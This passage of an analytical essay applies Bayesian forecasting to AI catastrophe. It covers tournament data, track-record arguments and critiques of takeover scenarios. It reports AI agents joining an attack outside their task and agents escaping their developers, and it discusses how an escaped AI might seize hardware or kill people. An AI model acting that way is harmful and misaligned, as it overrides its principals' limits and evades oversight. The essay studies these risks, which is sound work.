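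More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, often after acknowledging that it was outside their task. A few called it unethical and left. These refusals would count as a miss for a forecast in which misaligned AIs all act together.

### The PHP flaws

The second case started with people using AI as intended. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. TNW reported that on 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws faster than website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

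Up to that point there was no trigger, since the researchers had permission. The trigger in the feared scenario was an attack that used the flaws, and this had happened by 26 October, when SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. It reported no sign of mass exploitation. It is unclear whether the attackers used AI, and a forecast about AI-driven attacks would need evidence that they did.

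| Stage | By 26 October |
|---|---|
| Trigger: someone attacks through the flaws | Yes, against decoys |
| Propagation: attacks spread to a large number of real sites | Not reported |
| Societal outcome: serious harm from the attacks | Not reported |
| Cost of precautions, counted separately | Several large sites restricted for a time |

Five days is too short to grade the second stage as a failure. Attackers who got into a site quietly might not use their access for weeks, and some owners install fixes very late. A 90-day window from the release would run until 19 January 2027. If it closes with no mass attack, people will disagree about why. The danger may have been smaller than it looked, or the rush to install the fixes and restrict access may have worked. A forecaster could have separated these explanations by giving one probability for a mass attack if most large sites installed the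 fixes within a week, and another if they didn't.

The precautions were the most visible disruption, and there may be more of the same kind. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted another rise in cyber incidents in mid-November. Most came with assurances that no attack was involved and explanations such as AI overloading a system or a hurried fix crashing it. He sounds unconvinced, but if the explanations are true, these incidents belong in the last row of the table, and a forecaster who predicted a wave of AI attacks shouldn't count them toward that prediction.

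## Whether success on early stages supports the later ones

After the July escape, Pueyo wrote that the doomers' other predictions had become more likely. An early success can have that effect in two ways. Fewer steps remain before a catastrophe. The people who predicted the completed step may also understand AI better than their critics do, which would be a reason to trust their predictions about the remaining steps. The two effects need separate calculations because they can differ greatly in size.

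### A completed step

The imaginary forecaster gave escape a 40% chance, wide spread 25% and $1 billion of damage 20%, for a joint forecast of 2%. If agents escape tomorrow, the joint forecast rises to 25% × 20% = 5%. The forecaster hasn't changed any opinion about spread or damage, and doesn't need to trust anybody more than before.

When an escape happens, the people who least expected it should raise their forecasts of catastrophe the most. Someone who had given an escape a 4% chance should multiply their forecast of catastrophe by 25, while someone who had given it a 95% chance should raise theirs by only about a twentieth.

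The increase disappears if defenders contain the agents, because that escape can no longer spread. After engineers dealt with the July agents, the chain would have had to start again from its first stage. The episode still gave observers evidence about how often agents escape, how escapes end, and whose opinions deserve more weight.

### More trust in a view

The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two views made the same event, measures how far an event should shift trust from one view to the other. Suppose an observer has 10% credence in a worried view, meaning that they think it 10% likely to be correct, and 90% credence in a rival view. Those are odds of 1 to 9. If the trigger happens,

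new odds = old odds × P(trigger given the worried view) / P(trigger given the rival view).

If the trigger had a 90% chance under the worried view and a 60% chance under the rival view, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 9, and the observer's credence in the worried view rises to about 14%. If the trigger had only a 10% chance under the rival view, the ratio is 9, the odds become even, and credence rises to 50%.

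The table also shows how the probability of catastrophe changes, assuming the worried view puts it at 50% after a trigger and the rival view at 1%.

| | Rival gave the trigger 60% | Rival gave the trigger 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the worried view if the trigger happens | 14% | 50% |
| Credence in the worried view if it doesn't | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Chance of catastrophe beforehand | 5.0% | 4.6% |
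| After the trigger, counting only the completed step | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After the trigger, counting the change in trust too | 8.0% | 25.5% |

The worried forecasters made the same correct prediction in both columns. How much the observer should change their mind depends as much on what the rival forecasters predicted as on that success. In the left column, a wrong prediction would also have hurt the worried view more than the correct one helped it, because a year without the trigger would have cut its odds to a quarter.

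Nobody recorded what sceptics expected before July 2026. After the escape that Anthropic reported in April, a sceptic in June might well have put the chance of another at 80%. Even if the worried side had been certain of another escape, the ratio of its probability to the sceptic's would then be no higher than 1.25.

A complete calculation includes the predictions that failed. Pueyo had feared that an AI would improve itself to superhuman level within hours, but he notes that self-improvement is instead taking months or years. Suppose slow self-improvement had a 40% chance under the worried view and an 80% chance under the rival view, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If this evidence is independent of the trigger, which had a ratio of 1.5, the two together reduce credence in the worried view to 7.7%, lower than before either event.

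Opponents rarely give figures for the same event, but two did in November 2026. In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether AI would soon speed up its own development enormously without needing more computing power. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The evidence will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if it happens and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

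The two men also disagree about how well very powerful AIs would treat people. A sudden acceleration wouldn't settle this disagreement, since Erdil could have been wrong about the speed and right about the treatment. Being right about one claim supports another only to the extent that both depend on the same reasoning.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to connect forecasters' short-term records with their views on catastrophe. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts and argued about them in teams. Hadshar reports these median answers on AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

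| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing each group's 2100 figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These estimates are only rough because each figure is a separate median, but they suggest that the groups disagreed less about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone than about whether there would be one.

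By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and four of those were about how capable AI had become. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
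| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this overstates the evidence because the results aren't independent. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to 3 than to 65. The experts were also surprised, though less than the other group.

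The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Someone who generally expects fast progress could therefore have a good record on AI without any special insight into it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

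The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result counts against the claim that good forecasters are known to be either calm or alarmed about AI. It doesn't show that skill in short-term forecasting is useless for long-term questions. Accuracy varied little among the participants, which makes any link hard to detect, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

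More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a No would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### Todd's comparison

Newer forecasts show the same pattern. Todd, whose October 2026 comparison found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, gives several examples:

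- Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.
- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

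All of this evidence concerns what happens before the trigger. Todd comes closest to effects on society when he discusses the economy. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. This shows that people can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how quickly it will change the world, although GDP doesn't measure catastrophe.

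### The argument from track record

Many people draw the broader conclusion from such results that those most worried about AI also seem to deserve more trust than their critics about the danger. The worried said for years that AI would improve very quickly, and the critics laughed at them and were wrong.

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, leans towards scepticism about an imminent superintelligence, but thinks the forecasting record on capabilities favours those who expect one over many of their critics. He adds that the best sceptical arguments are only about how quickly and how far AI will transform the world, not the direction of change.

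Success in forecasting AI progress is a good reason to place some trust in forecasts of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. Anyone who expected today's AI twenty years ago had to rely on such arguments. If they led to correct forecasts of progress, the sceptics have less reason to dismiss similar arguments about danger.

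But much of the recent success was possible without such a theory. Todd says his forecasts were too low mainly because he doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Someone could have made more accurate forecasts just by extending that trend, and the trend gives no information about whether an AI will turn on its developers.

The record also doesn't distinguish people worried about catastrophe from people who expect rapid progress and a good outcome. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 90% and the worried group 88%, but they put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% respectively. The arrival of such an AI would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.98 (88/90), which is almost no evidence for either side. Its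 date could be more informative, because the worried group expected events to move much faster.

People sometimes attribute to trust an increase in worry that comes only from an early stage having happened. Suppose someone gave very fast progress a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 30% chance if that happened, for a joint forecast of 6%. Once fast progress is certain, the forecast rises fivefold to 30%, without the person deferring to anyone. Trust in the worried camp would be a reason to change the 30% itself.

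The tournament's closing survey measured this effect. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median risk of extinction by 2100 of 0.225%, which rose to 1% if they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Critics who were wrong about progress should therefore be more worried than they were, even if they think the worried camp was right by luck. But the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after such an AI exists.

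Being wrong about an early stage also does little to discredit a forecaster's view of later ones. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) denies that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. According to Todd, Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that AI would succeed in mathematics. Nearly everyone in the tournament would have shared Marcus's denial, so his mistake about mathematics is a poor reason to reject it, and he will deserve little credit if humanity survives.

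### Long on computers, short on killing

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that extinction scenarios focus on the wrong stage. They describe at great length how a misaligned superintelligence could come about, but cover the killing "in two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but doubts that it could kill nearly everyone.

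Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks *AI 2027* treats the physical world like a computer that a clever enough program can hack. Moving the materials for a machine civilisation around the world would take a long time, and somebody would notice the preparations for a simultaneous global attack.

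The engineer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) makes a similar point in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, drawing on his experience of selling hardware. Suppliers send the wrong part, a factory takes three months to make a chip, and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat, which a more intelligent customer can't speed up.

The complaint identifies a serious weakness, even though the length of an argument isn't evidence. If the final stage has a 1% chance given everything before it, the whole chain can't be more than 1% likely, however well the writer has proved the earlier stages. A good record of predicting AI progress doesn't raise that limit, because it supports the early stages, which the scenario already argues at length.

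The complaint is less fair to the wider literature. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, 2025) addresses readers who ask how AI could kill everyone, and it sorts the scenarios by who, if anyone, would be responsible. It presents them as preventable possibilities, so it is more useful for showing how this might happen than how likely it is. Teams in the 2022 tournament also argued about methods. Some named engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, while others replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places.

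How much the physical obstacles matter depends on the harm and the date in the forecast. A pathogen copies itself, so spreading one takes far less transport than building factories. But an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity, unless it had already built machines to replace them. If it needs to survive, it faces the slow construction that Kaveh and Hotz describe. An AI could do $1 billion of damage without building anything. The objection is strong against extinction by 2030, weaker against extinction by 2100, and nearly irrelevant to the lower thresholds. Physical obstacles are a reason to expect delay, but they don't justify the "Probably Ever" in Kaveh's title.

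### Expecting a stronger opponent to win

The usual reply to Kaveh is that people can predict an outcome without knowing exactly how it will happen. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say which moves will decide the game, but can be almost certain of losing. If the beginner could predict the grandmaster's moves, the grandmaster wouldn't be much better than the beginner. A superintelligence might similarly win by a method that no human has thought of.

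This reply refutes one bad inference, that no route exists because nobody can describe a convincing one. People also tend to underestimate the likelihood of possibilities left off a list, as the mechanics did in the experiment about cars that won't start.

It doesn't establish that the AI would win. Kaveh anticipates the comparison to chess and answers that the physical world is different. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and skill decides nearly everything. A grandmaster who started without a queen and both rooks would probably lose to a good club player. An escaped AI would also start with a severe handicap, since humans own the factories and can cut off the electricity. The comparison needs some estimate of how much extra intelligence would make up for a given lack of resources, and chess can't provide one.

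The worried group in the adversarial collaboration had a better comparison. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out, though none could have said how. That contest took place in the physical world, but it often lasted for centuries or longer, and the animals couldn't recognise the threat and organise against it. The comparison supports an eventual defeat better than a sudden one. On that longer timescale the two groups almost agreed, because the median worried participant saw a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the median sceptic saw 30%. (These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.)

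The chess comparison also assumes that the AI is a much stronger opponent. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the scenario's assumption that the leading AI would rapidly gain "godlike economic and destructive powers" (vitalik, 2025). If defenders have AI that is nearly as good, they aren't beginners facing a grandmaster. A forecaster who relies on the comparison should therefore state how far ahead the AI would be, what resources it would start with, and how long it would need.

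### What to look for after an escape

Two people can both predict that AI agents will escape, even if one expects the stronger opponent to win and the other expects physical obstacles to stop it. They should disagree about what happens when people try to remove agents that resist. The table gives invented probabilities for the next large escape by such agents.

| Observation | Stronger-opponent view | Physical-obstacles view | If it happens | If it doesn't |
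|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 for the first view | 2 to 1 for the second |
| Two weeks after defenders start removing them, agents still hold 1,000 computers | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 for the first view | 1.75 to 1 for the second |
| Agents get new hardware built, delivered and running, and keep it after losing the stolen computers | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 for the first view | 1.24 to 1 for the second |

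Another break-in would hardly help distinguish between the views. Survival on stolen computers would be better evidence, though Kaveh could reasonably reply that hacking computers was never the difficult part. The event in the last row would be the most informative if it happened, because the agents would have used their control of computers to gain control of physical equipment while people were trying to stop them. An observer with 10% credence in the stronger-opponent view should then raise it to 69%. If the event doesn't happen, credence should fall only to about 8%, because the event is unlikely in any one escape even if that view is correct.

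The July incident couldn't test the last two rows, because those agents weren't trying to collect computers. A single failure by weak agents wouldn't help decide between the two views either, since both predict it. Several escapes by increasingly capable models would be more informative. If defenders with good AI of their own needed hours to remove the first agents, days for the next and weeks for the ones after that, each escape would add support for the stronger-opponent view. If removal still took hours even for far more capable agents, the worried camp's record on AI progress would be a poor reason to expect the later stages.
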